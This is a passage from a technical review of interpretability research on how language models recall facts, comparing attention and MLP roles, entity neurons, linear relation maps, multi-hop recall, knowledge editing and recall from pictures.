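Lu and colleagues repeated the extraction test on Llama-3.2-3B with English prompts, counting only the first layer with a match. Attention in layer 15 stood out. They intended this rule to exclude MLPs that repeat an answer, but they applied it to attention and MLPs separately, so an MLP's first match would still count even if attention had matched earlier.

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* similarly summarises the current picture as attention retrieving the attribute from MLPs at earlier positions. Other recent experiments suggest a larger role for the MLPs at the last token. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) uses attribution patching, which estimates the effects of activation patching from gradients. In every language model tested, attention and MLPs were both active at the subject in early layers and at the last token in middle-to-late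 layers. This supports a contribution from both, but it doesn't show whether the MLPs retrieve the fact, promote a category or strengthen an answer.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) switched off the MLPs in a window of neighbouring layers and measured the fall in the answer's log probability. The fall was largest in layers 12 to 18 of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and in layers 20 to 26 of Mistral-7B. They report a larger effect for MLPs than for attention. But if the intervention covers the whole prompt, it also removes the attributes that MLPs add at the subject, so the result would be compatible with attention delivering the answer. The same MLPs also support false answers, since incorrect tokens were more often unusually dependent on them than correct tokens were.

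The roles of attention and the MLPs may also depend on the model family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models, including versions of GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek. At the subject's last token, early MLPs mattered most in GPT and LLaMA models, but early attention mattered more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. These experiments show that a result from GPT-2 XL may not hold in a newer model of the same general design, though they don't measure what delivers the answer at the prediction position.

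### How an MLP can complete an answer that attention delivered

Geva et al. and Merullo et al. can both be right, partly because they studied different facts. CounterFact mixes many relations, most of which allow several subjects to share an answer. Merullo et al. saw the switch from subject to answer only in one-to-one relations such as capitals. An extraction rate averaged over CounterFact could hide a switch that occurs in a minority of prompts.

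The prompts also differed. Geva and colleagues gave the model an unfinished statement, while Merullo and colleagues first gave it an answered question as an example. The example makes the relation clear before the model reaches the second country, and may lead it to apply a general operation such as naming the capital. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Lv and colleagues saw the capital replace the country's name without a worked example.

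Different models probably explain less. Both teams studied GPT-J, and Merullo and colleagues found the switch there too.

Another difference is that Merullo and colleagues decoded the whole residual stream before and after an MLP, while Geva and colleagues decoded only what each block added. The two measures can give conflicting results for the same run, as these invented scores show.

| | Poland | Warsaw | Berlin | city |
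|---|---|---|---|---|
| State before the layer | **8** | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention adds | 1 | **4** | 0 | 0 |
| State after attention | **9** | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| MLP adds | −3 | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| State after the MLP | 6 | **8** | 2 | 2 |

Attention extracts "Warsaw" by Geva and colleagues' measure, and the MLP extracts nothing because its output decodes to "city" as the top word. The MLP does make the switch by Merullo and colleagues' measure, since the stream decodes as "Poland" before it and "Warsaw" after it. Both descriptions are correct. The MLP that Lv and colleagues examined in layer 10 of GPT-2 small resembles the one in the table, because its output also decoded to neither the country nor the capital.

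In these scores, only attention separates Warsaw from Berlin, since the MLP raises both equally. If the MLP instead added 3 to "Warsaw", 1 to "Berlin" and 4 to "city", it would favour Warsaw over Berlin by two points and still have no extraction event. To find out which block supplies the link between Poland and Warsaw, researchers have to compare how strongly each block's output favours Warsaw over other capitals, and check whether that preference changes with the country. Neither the extraction rate nor the layer of the switch can show this.

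## What is settled at the subject before the relation is applied

How much an MLP at the prediction position has left to retrieve depends on whether the state at the subject already contains the attribute or only identifies the subject.

### When the relation and the subject start to control the answer

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to show that the relation reaches the prediction position before the subject does. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) measured the gap with activation patching in four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters.

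The relation test uses two prompts about the same country, "The capital of France is" and "The official language of France is". Agarwal copied the final token's state from the language prompt into the capital prompt, one layer at a time. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "French", the copied state controls which relation the model applies. The subject test changes the country instead, copying the state from "The capital of Japan is" into "The capital of France is", and succeeds if the model answers "Tokyo".

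Agarwal tested every second layer and looked for the first one where more than 40% of the copies succeeded, if the next layer tested also exceeded 40%.

| Model (layers) | Relation takes control | Subject takes control | Gap | Gap with a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (28) | layer 6 | layer 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B (32) | layer 10 | layer 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (36) | layer 16 | layer 32 | 16 | 10 |
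| Phi-2 (32) | layer 14 | layer 24 | 10 | 6 |

The order was the same at every threshold from 20% to 50%, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the threshold because the relation's influence builds up gradually.

In a further test, where both the relation and the country differed, Agarwal copied the state from a prompt about Japan's language into one about France's capital. The answer "French" would mean that the model applied the copied relation, language, to the receiving prompt's country, France. "Japanese" would mean that it gave the other prompt's answer. In the middle layers, the models usually gave the first kind of answer. At the best layer for each model, 79% to 86% of answers were of this kind, and at most 11% were the other prompt's answer. The second kind became the most common in late layers, at about the point where the subject test began to succeed.

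The subject test can't show whether attention has delivered "Tokyo" or only "Japan" by then, because later layers could still look up the capital. The test with two differences has the same weakness, since "Japanese" could come from a finished answer or from a state that contains "Japan" and "official language".

The late start is also consistent with some information about Japan reaching the final token earlier. After the copy, attention in the remaining layers still reads "France" from the prompt, and a state from the middle layers might contain too little information about Japan to outweigh what attention adds about France.

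Agarwal also copied the state at the country's own token. In early and middle layers, this made the model answer "Tokyo" in 90% to 100% of cases, while copying the final token's state did so in about 2.4%. In late layers, copying at the country did so in 2% to 4% of cases and copying at the final token in 88% to 97%. Agarwal concludes that the information about the subject is present early and only its routing happens late.

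That conclusion is too strong if "information" includes the capital. In the first layers, the state at "Japan" is little more than the word itself, so copying it is much like editing the prompt. The late failures are more informative because they show the layer by which the rest of the model no longer needs to read the subject.

### What the subject's state absorbs from earlier words

All eight of Agarwal's templates put the relation first, as in "The capital of France is". Even though "France" came after "capital of", the model often answered "French" when the final token's state specified the language relation. This is evidence that an MLP at "France" did not retrieve only "Paris", which the word order would have allowed. The state at "France" must have contained the language too, or enough information about the country for a later component to find it.

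This evidence is narrow because five of the eight templates concern words, such as plurals and opposites, and only two of the three factual templates, capitals and languages, use the same subjects.

Other context can change the subject's state in a more specific way. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. The year comes before the subject, and the relation comes after it. In four models with about 8 billion parameters each, they copied the state at the end of the player's name from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt. This raised the 2010 club's score, lowered the 2020 club's score and left the average score of the player's other clubs almost unchanged.

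Niwa and colleagues tested whether the copied state contains the player and the year as two separate pieces of information, which later layers then combine. They estimated from other subjects what a change of year usually adds to the state. Adding only this shared part had at most about a quarter of the copied state's effect, so most of the change was specific to the subject. This is some of the clearest evidence that the model combines facts at the subject before the relation appears.

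The year also reached the prediction position directly, without going through the subject, and MLPs in the upper layers turned it into a preference for the right answer. The model used both routes on most prompts. The upper-layer MLPs might retrieve the club, or they might select among clubs that attention had already supplied.

The words after the subject can contribute too. *Back Attention* (2025) describes four stages in the recall of a single fact: the model enriches the subject's state, extracts attributes from it, then repeats both steps at the relation's tokens.

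### How many layers have to process the subject

A model may need only some of its layers to prepare the subject. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest sets of layers that suffice. They used 2,000 correctly answered CounterFact prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers).

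In an example such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first find where the processing of the name can stop. They take the name's state after a given layer and reuse it in every higher layer, while the rest of the prompt runs as usual. The end point is the earliest layer for which the model still answers "German". On average, it was layer 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen.

Hochman and colleagues then search for layers below the end point that Merkel's name can skip. A skipped layer receives the states from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, while Merkel's state passes directly to the next layer that isn't skipped. Starting from the initial token vectors, the search makes the longest jump that preserves the answer "German", then repeats this from the new layer. If it can jump to layer 4 and then to layer 8, the set of layers kept is {4, 8}. They call this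 set a minimal attribute-computation path.

The average path had about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen, not counting the initial vectors, so a single layer was usually not enough to prepare the subject. The paper's title calls the process non-contiguous, which describes Qwen better than Llama. Paths skipped at least one layer in 78.6% of Qwen's cases and 33.1% of Llama's, so about two-thirds of Llama's paths used every layer up to their end.

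Hochman and colleagues conclude that the attribute is fully available at the end point. Their test shows only that the name needs no further processing at its own position. All later tokens still go through every attention block and MLP, so a state that merely identified Merkel would also pass the test if those components could supply "German". The comparison with Bill Gates doesn't distinguish these two possibilities, because he differs from Merkel in both identity and mother tongue.

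Their follow-up tests suggest that something other than a finished attribute often leaves the subject:

- When they replaced Merkel's state with Bill Gates's in the layers after the end point, the model failed in more than 99% of cases. Later tokens therefore still have to read the subject after that point.
- When they supplied the end point's state to all higher layers but used Bill Gates's states below it, Llama failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. In those cases, later tokens also needed something that they read from the subject earlier.
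- In about 15% of paths, that reading had to start in the first layer, when the model is unlikely to have computed the attribute.

A later component may have combined this early information with the relation, or used it only to recognise the name. Most of the prompts also put the relation before the subject, and each "layer" in a path includes both its attention block and its MLP. The paths therefore can't show whether an MLP recalled the fact, or whether it did so without using the relation. Hochman and colleagues found no strong general effect of word order, but they had few prompts that put the subject first.

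When they allowed a path to end anywhere in the network, they found a different path for 80.1% of Llama's facts and 82.7% of Qwen's. These alternatives were longer, at about eight layers in Llama and nine in Qwen, and ended much later, at layers 13.9 and 18.1 on average. Joining the start of one path to the end of the other also worked for about a third of the prompts.

A model may have several paths to a fact without storing several copies of it. Part of the work on a subject is general, such as combining the pieces of a name, and different layers may be able to do it. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the alternative paths do not show what the model does in an ordinary run. Their search was greedy, so it may have missed other paths. The layer where a path ends also depends on the intervention. When the skipped layers received an earlier state of Merkel's name instead of Bill Gates's,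 Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.7 on average.

### Neurons that recognise a subject

Yona and colleagues found neurons for individual subjects in the early layers where much of this processing takes place. They call these neurons "entity cells", after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical neuron that responds to one particular person.

Their search covers 200 well-known people, places and titles from PopQA, a collection of factual questions. For each one they use phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump", and record every MLP neuron's activation at the end of the name. They convert the activations to a common scale using 399 general prompts, then compute

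stability = (mean activation)² / standard deviation

A neuron with activations of 9, 10 and 11 scores about 122, while one with 2, 10 and 18 scores about 15, although both average 10. The highest-scoring neuron is the candidate for that subject. 99% of the candidates were in the first six of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers.

Dai and colleagues found their late neurons by varying only the wording of a fact. Yona and colleagues keep the subject fixed but change the requested attribute, so their score favours neurons that don't depend on the relation. The two kinds of neuron could work in sequence. If the prompt asks for Ireland's capital, the subject neurons could identify Ireland, and the late neurons could then make "Dublin" more likely at the end.

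To test whether a candidate matters, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors down to −3. At −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump hardly changed (0.996). Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test for this kind of selective effect. But a negative factor reverses the neuron's usual output, which can do more damage than switching it off. The result therefore shows that the neuron can disrupt recall of the subject, but not that recall requires it.

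The second experiment replaces the name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?" Yona and colleagues set the state at "X" to an average over many subjects, then activated a single neuron. Given the real name, the model ranked a correct answer in its top five for 109 questions about the 131 subjects, and the experiment used only those questions. With the average state alone, the model ranked a correct answer in its top five for 1.8% of them. Activating the subject's own neuron raised this to 63.3%, while activating another subject's neuron left it at 1.8%.

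The comparison with another subject's neuron is a strong control, because a general boost to answers would have appeared with that neuron too. But the activation was often unnatural, because Yona and colleagues multiplied its difference from the average by up to 200. They also chose the best of nine factors for each subject.

The results were much weaker outside the Qwen family.

| Model | Neurons with a selective effect when reversed | Of these, neurons that restored answers when activated |
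|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 of 200 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 of 200 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 of 200 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 200 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 of 200 | 5 |

Some of the neurons may respond to a word instead of a subject. In Qwen2.5-7B, the search finds the same neuron for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and the same neuron for Troy and Helen of Troy. The longer name in each pair ends with the shorter one, and the search uses the activation at the end of the name. But most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to one neuron, and "Paris" written in several scripts led to another, so at least some of the neurons respond to more than a fixed string of letters.

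If activating one neuron helps to answer different questions about Obama, its output vector must contain several of his attributes or enable other layers to supply them. Yona and colleagues call these neurons access points, which fits the second possibility better. Either way, the model does this step without the relation, but if the neuron only identifies Obama, the model still has to retrieve the facts about him later.

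### Attention and MLPs at the subject

Entity cells are MLP neurons, and the best evidence for them comes from Qwen2.5-7B. Yet Choe and colleagues concluded that attention matters more than MLPs for processing the subject in Qwen models, though their experiments gave partly conflicting results.

The first experiment adds noise to the subject's initial vectors, then restores the output of one attention block or MLP to its normal value. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, restoring early attention outputs at the end of the subject's name recovered much of the answer's probability. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring early MLP outputs did so.

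The second experiment starts from a restored state but keeps chosen attention blocks or MLPs at their noisy values. If those components matter, the recovery should shrink. The table shows how much it shrank when Choe and colleagues chose the layers where the effects were most concentrated.

| Model | Attention kept noisy | MLPs kept noisy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
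| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen (1.5B) | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, Qwen, like LLaMA, depends far more on MLPs than on attention. Choe and colleagues argue that the experiment underestimates attention because information can bypass a disrupted attention block. Another explanation is that early attention gathers information that the MLPs need. Restoring attention would then help by giving the MLPs a good input, but disrupting the MLPs would still prevent recall.

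In a third experiment, they set the updates at the end of the subject's name to zero in five neighbouring layers, then counted how many of the top 50 words for the subject resembled words from Wikipedia passages about it. Blocking early attention lowered this count substantially in Qwen models, while early MLPs mattered more in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. But a lower count doesn't show that the model would give a wrong answer.

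Choe and colleagues tested whether the difference between the models arises because early attention combines the tokens of a name. They repeated the first experiment with 100 sentences whose subjects were single tokens, and the difference remained. MLP size, the number of attention heads, the type of attention and the vocabulary did not explain it. The difference also does not follow model families exactly, because LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the third experiment.

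### Readable attributes and used attributes

Finding an attribute in the subject's state doesn't show that the model uses it. Later attention heads may never read it, or they may read only the subject's identity, and an MLP at the prediction position then retrieves the attribute.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, measured the two things separately. For each relation, they approximated everything the model does between the subject's state *s* and the final state *o* with a single linear map:

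o ≈ βWs + b

The matrix *W* is an average of the model's gradients on eight example subjects. It describes how small changes in *s* change *o*. The vector *b* is the same for all subjects, and β corrects for *W*'s tendency to underestimate the size of the changes.

The first measure, faithfulness, is how often this map predicts the same first token as the full model for new subjects. The second, causality, is how often researchers can use the map in reverse to change the model's answer. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they compute

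Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

where *o′* is the final state for a guitarist such as Cat Stevens. They add Δs to the state at "Miles Davis" and check whether "guitar" becomes the top prediction. In practice they use an approximate inverse.

For 48% of the 47 relations, the map agreed with the model on most subjects. The map worked much less well when applied to the subject's initial vectors, so the early layers had added something the map depended on. For some relations, such as a company's chief executive, the model often answered correctly but the map did not reproduce its answer.

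These results are relevant to late retrieval because of how *W* is computed. Suppose a late MLP contained a neuron active only for Miles Davis and musical instruments, like neuron A in the invented example. It would be inactive on the eight other musicians, with a gradient near zero, so *W* would not include its effect. If the map still predicts "trumpet" for Miles Davis, the model probably doesn't need such a neuron. Relations for which the map fails are therefore better places to look for late, subject-specific neurons.

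A faithful map doesn't prove that the state at "Miles Davis" contains "trumpet". *W* covers all the later layers, including attention heads whose weights can link a subject to its attribute. Such a link is close to linear, as in an associative memory, so the map would include it. Also, when Hernandez and colleagues estimated the map, they put seven other examples of the relation before each prompt, so the model could infer the relation by the time it reached the subject.

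Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, avoided this by using the same neutral prompt, such as "Russia is known for", for every relation. They used gradients from other subjects of the same type to rank the words that the subject's state promotes, then looked up the rank of the model's answer to the actual question. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the score based on this rank had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the linear map agreed with the model. That share was 87.5% for capitals but only 7.5% for people's fathers.

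Much of what makes an attribute easy to read seems to be in place whichever relation the prompt asks for. Prominent attributes are easier to read. When the model wrote freely about a subject, it mentioned a city's country 96% of the time and a person's father 11% of the time. But Rohweder and colleagues counted agreement with whatever the model answered, right or wrong, so part of the low score for fathers may come from guesses. Relations with few possible answers, such as a person's gender, also do better than their prominence would suggest.

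Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on pretrained models and found a considerably weaker signal for an attribute in the subject's initial vectors than in the middle and late layers. But the signal's strength doesn't show when the model uses it, and some attributes may become easiest for a probe to detect only after attention has finished moving information from the subject.

Hernandez and colleagues also built an "attribute lens", which applies a relation's linear map to the model's states layer by layer. It can reveal an attribute that those states encode but that never appears in the output.

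A successful edit changes the model's answer, so it is better evidence of use than a successful reading, but it doesn't show that the model stores the attribute at the subject. Hernandez and colleagues describe the edited state as an approximation of the other subject's state. If the edit makes "Miles Davis" resemble Cat Stevens in general, an MLP at the prediction position could look up the guitar from this new identity. To rule that out, researchers could ask for the edited subject's birthplace and check that the model still answers Alton, Illinois, where Miles Davis was born.

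## Questions that force a late lookup

In most of the prompts so far, the text names the subject, so the early layers can prepare its attributes as soon as they process the name. They have less opportunity to do this with "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", because the last fact the model needs is about Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. The model has to identify Texas before it can look up its capital, Austin. Similarly, if a model is shown a photograph of a glacier and asked which country the glacier is in, it has to recognise the glacier first. If only early MLPs could retrieve facts, models should fail on such questions unless they can guess the answer.

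Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) examined the two steps separately in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Here the model has to identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recall his mother. They call Stevie Wonder the bridge entity.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the Dallas prompt through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single neurons are hard to interpret, so the team trained a substitute for the MLPs. Many of the substitute's 30 million "features" correspond to recognisable concepts. For each prompt, the team drew a graph of which features activate which others, then grouped related features by hand.

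In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general. The Texas and "capital" features together activate features that promote "Austin". The model also uses a shortcut that bypasses this chain.

Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for capitals in general hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for capitals in general, it gave answers that weren't capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento". When the replacement wasn't a US state, they sometimes had to activate its features more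 strongly.

The swap is good evidence that the second step depends on the state found in the first. It doesn't show whether an MLP stores the link between California and Sacramento, because the California features may already encode several of the state's attributes, with "capital" selecting one of them.

The location of this step is also uncertain. "Capital" comes before "Dallas" in the prompt, so the model could combine Texas and "capital" at either "Dallas" or "is". Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, a website for exploring such graphs, has an annotated graph of the same prompt for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Features that promote capital cities are active at "is" in that graph, but Claude may work differently. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, which a later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site, describes as a problem because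 attention carries the information between positions. Lindsey and colleagues present the case as proof that the mechanism exists, not that it is common. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The order of the two steps

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied many more two-step prompts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and removed those that a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, they dropped this prompt for any model that named Yoko Ono after "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". From the rest, they took prompts for which the model gave both the bridge and the final answer correctly, up to 100 for each type of bridge entity. This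 left 172 to 656 prompts per model.

They used Patchscopes to read the model's states. This method copies a state into a second prompt and lets the model describe it. The second prompt contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by "x". The state from "Imagine" replaces the state at "x", and if the model then writes about John Lennon, the state counts as containing the bridge. The table shows how often this worked and the average first layer at which it did. The last two columns apply the extraction test that Geva and colleagues used on one-step prompts.

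| Model (layers) | Bridge readable at the first subject | Answer readable at the last token | Attention has an extraction event | MLPs have an extraction event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 73%, layer 16.2 | 25.5% | 33.2% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 71%, layer 16.9 | 28.8% | 68.5% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 | 9.7% | 17.6% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 86%, layer 30.7 | 21.9% | 48.1% |
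| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 | 11.5% | 36.4% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 77%, layer 13.5 | 27.9% | 38.9% |

In all six models, the bridge appeared at "Imagine" before the answer appeared at the last token. MLPs had more extraction events than attention did, whereas Geva and colleagues found the opposite for one-step prompts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

But these events come too late to mark the lookup. In LLaMA 2 7B, the first MLP event was at layer 25.2 on average, nine layers after the answer became readable. In LLaMA 3 70B, the delay was 37 layers. By then, the MLPs may only have been strengthening an answer already present. An earlier MLP or an attention head could have first supplied it, since Patchscopes can read answers that direct decoding misses.

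Word order is a bigger problem. Both "spouse" and "performer" come before "Imagine", so MLPs at "Imagine" could do both steps, and attention could then carry "Yoko Ono" to the last token. A two-step prompt in this order forces the second lookup into later layers, but doesn't force it to happen at the prediction position.

Some evidence suggests that the answer does appear at the subject. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions with two to four steps. In two-step questions, the final answer was often readable at the subject's last token, on average from layer 3.8 in GPT-J and layer 5.2 in Llama-3-8B. In four-step questions, Llama-3-8B's final answer became readable at the prompt's last token (layer 4.2) before the first bridge became readable at the subject (layer 5.6). They found no such inversion between the two positions in two-step questions.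 They extend Geva and colleagues' account of recall by proposing that shallow MLPs also recall facts needed for later steps.

An answer that is readable in layer 4 may still be a guess. If a question asks for someone's country, the model can narrow the options before it has identified the person. Keeping only the questions the model answers correctly doesn't remove the ones it can guess. Descriptions generated from shallow layers can also contain the right name by chance, so Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with filters. The inversion remained for four-step questions in Llama-3-8B.

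### How often models complete the second step

The same study indicates how reliable these lookups are. The table includes only questions for which the model knew every individual fact, so a model that could always combine its facts would score 100%. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Steps | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% (233 of 531) | 59% (609 of 1,029) |
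| 3 | 27% (133 of 499) | 41% (330 of 807) |
| 4 | 19% (42 of 220) | 41% (275 of 672) |

Biran and colleagues think such failures happen because the model finds the bridge too late. The remaining layers may lack the fact needed for the second step, even if earlier layers have it. The researchers tested this with "back-patching", in which they recorded the state at one position in a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the model continue from there. This lets earlier layers process the later state.

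For prompts that the model got wrong although it could recall each fact on its own, back-patching at the first subject produced the correct answer in 32% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, and back-patching at the last token did so in 36% to 62%. Back-patching never caused the model to fail a prompt that it had already answered correctly.

These rates are upper limits, because a prompt counted as a success if any combination of layers worked. A 32-layer model has up to 496 combinations, and Biran and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the right one in advance is still an unsolved problem. The same rule makes a score of 100% easy to reach for prompts with correct answers.

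Back-patching may also work by strengthening a correct answer that the model has already retrieved. In 33% to 65% of the failed cases, Patchscopes could already decode the correct answer at the last token. If the model had retrieved Yoko Ono but then predicted another name, the later layers did not lack the fact.

Training can improve two-step recall. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) presents a training method for reasoning without written steps. When the fine-tuning data contained the necessary facts, the method's accuracy on two-step questions was more than 20% above that of other methods without written reasoning and close to that of models that wrote out their steps.

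### Editing the MLPs that serve the second step

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens at the last token to look for the second step in GPT-J, which has 28 layers (*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*). The bridge was most visible in layers 15 to 17 and the answer in layers 21 to 24. When the prompt named the bridge directly, as in "The capital of Spain is", the country's name had no clear peak before the answer began to appear.

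They then changed the last token's state to minimize the bridge's probability while changing other words' scores as little as possible. Doing this in layers 17 to 19 lowered the final probability of the answer. Doing the same with an unrelated word had no clear effect, and neither did removing the country's name in one-step prompts. The model therefore seems to use the bridge at the last token to find the answer in two-step prompts.

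Their evidence that MLPs use the bridge to retrieve the answer is weaker. When they removed the bridge (such as "Spain") from an MLP's output, the probability of the answer ("Madrid") fell in layers 17 to 21. But they decoded that probability from the same altered output, not from the model's final state. GPT-J's vectors have far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has words, so lowering the score of "Spain" also changes the scores of related words. The probability of "Madrid" could therefore fall even if the MLP had not used "Spain" to retrieve it. Using an unrelated word as a control would not reveal this.

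Zhang and colleagues' editing experiments are more informative. They used PMET, which edits MLP weights much as ROME does. After an ordinary edit that changes Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford, the model should say "Hartford" when asked for the capital of the country where Barcelona is located. When the edited fact was the second step, as it is here, GPT-J gave the new answer to only 2.9% of questions. When it was the first step, as in a question about the mayor of Spain's capital, accuracy was 64.3%.

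An ordinary edit takes effect when an early MLP processes "Spain". The Barcelona question doesn't contain that word, so the edit has no effect unless a similar state arises in the edited layers. This explains why the edit fails, but it doesn't show that a deeper MLP stores "Madrid", since attention heads could also supply it.

Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second edit to deeper MLPs, using two-step prompts. On a larger set of questions where the edited facts came after the first step, accuracy rose from 6.5% to 33.4%, and the share of old answers fell from 41.9% to 24.3%. They also tried leaving out parts of the method, on a different set of questions:

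| Edit | New answer to multi-step questions | New answer to the direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Early MLPs only (PMET) | 15.9% | 88.2% |
| Early MLPs, then deeper MLPs with two-step prompts | 28.4% | 99.6% |
| Deeper MLPs only, with two-step prompts | 23.1% | 66.6% |
| Early MLPs, then deeper MLPs with one-step prompts | 17.7% | 100.0% |
| Early MLPs, then early MLPs with two-step prompts | 15.1% | 99.6% |

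Most of the gain required both the deeper layers and the two-step prompts. This is consistent with a lookup in the deeper layers that responds differently to an inferred "Spain" than to a written one. But Zhang and colleagues built the editing prompts from facts in the same dataset as the test questions, so part of the gain could come from overlap between the two. As with Dai and colleagues' edits to BERT, a successful edit doesn't show that the MLPs stored the old answer.

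In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) analyzed individual neurons, using the scores that Yu and Ananiadou developed for query and value neurons. They conclude that the bridge acts through query neurons, which activate value neurons for the next step in later layers. Editing the layers that contain both kinds improved accuracy on multi-step questions over PMET by 9.4% in GPT-J and 37.5% in Qwen3-8B. Leaving out the value layers reduced performance by 40.5%, compared with 16.5% for the query layers. In GPT-J, value neurons were most common in the middle to deep layers and rare in the deepest ones.

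They also report that switching off 27 critical neurons reduced accuracy to 3.2%, though these neurons may promote whole categories of answers.

### Recall from pictures

Pictures delay the first step in another way. A vision-language model such as LLaVA converts a picture into vectors and feeds them to a language model alongside the question. These vectors don't resemble the vectors for words, so the language model may need many layers to identify what the picture shows.

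*Too Late to Recall* tests 14 vision-language models on factual questions about pictured entities. The researchers asked each model what the picture showed and discarded the question if the model misidentified it. They collected 1,000 valid questions per model this way, then asked the underlying language model the same questions with the entity named in text instead of pictured. Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures than their language models did with text. The table shows the five models that the researchers studied in detail.

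| Model | Accuracy with the name | Accuracy with the picture | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 44% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 37% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 0% |

To find the layers responsible, they took 100 correctly answered questions per model and added random noise to the initial vectors of the name or picture. For each attention block and MLP, they then estimated how much the change in its output contributed to the change in the prediction:

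score = |Σ gradient × (normal output − output with noise)|

The sum runs over the entries of the output vector. When the entity was shown in a picture, Gemma and Qwen had high scores at two sites, in early layers at the entity and in later layers at the last token. Language models given the entity's name had high scores at the same two sites. The three LLaVA models, also given pictures, had high scores only in the later layers at the last token.

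This is some of the best evidence that late retrieval is possible, because the LLaVA models had answered all 100 of these questions correctly. But attention is active at the late site too, and some of the correct answers may have been guesses.

Linear probes support the explanation that LLaVA recognises the entity late. Probes trained to identify the pictured entity from the states at the question's tokens had low accuracy until the middle-to-late layers in the LLaVA models, but high accuracy at every layer in Gemma and Qwen.

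They then tried to restore the missing early step. For each LLaVA model, they chose 100 questions that it got wrong and its language model got right. They recorded the language model's early MLP outputs at the entity's name and copied them into the LLaVA model. This corrected 35% of the answers on average. Copying the same outputs to a random position corrected 16%, and back-patching with a fixed range of layers corrected 13%.

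The random copies account for almost half of the 35%, so the outputs helped even when they weren't in the best place. The researchers chose that place using gradients that pointed towards the language model's answer, which favours the main method over the random one. The outputs may also identify the glacier without containing its country, so the experiment doesn't show that early MLPs retrieve the fact.

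Asking the models to reason in writing also helped, possibly because the entity's name then appears as text. LLaVA-1.5-13B improved from 28% to 37%, although LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by one point. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points even though it had lost little recall with pictures, so reasoning doesn't only help models that recognise entities late.

### Whether one-step questions use the same route

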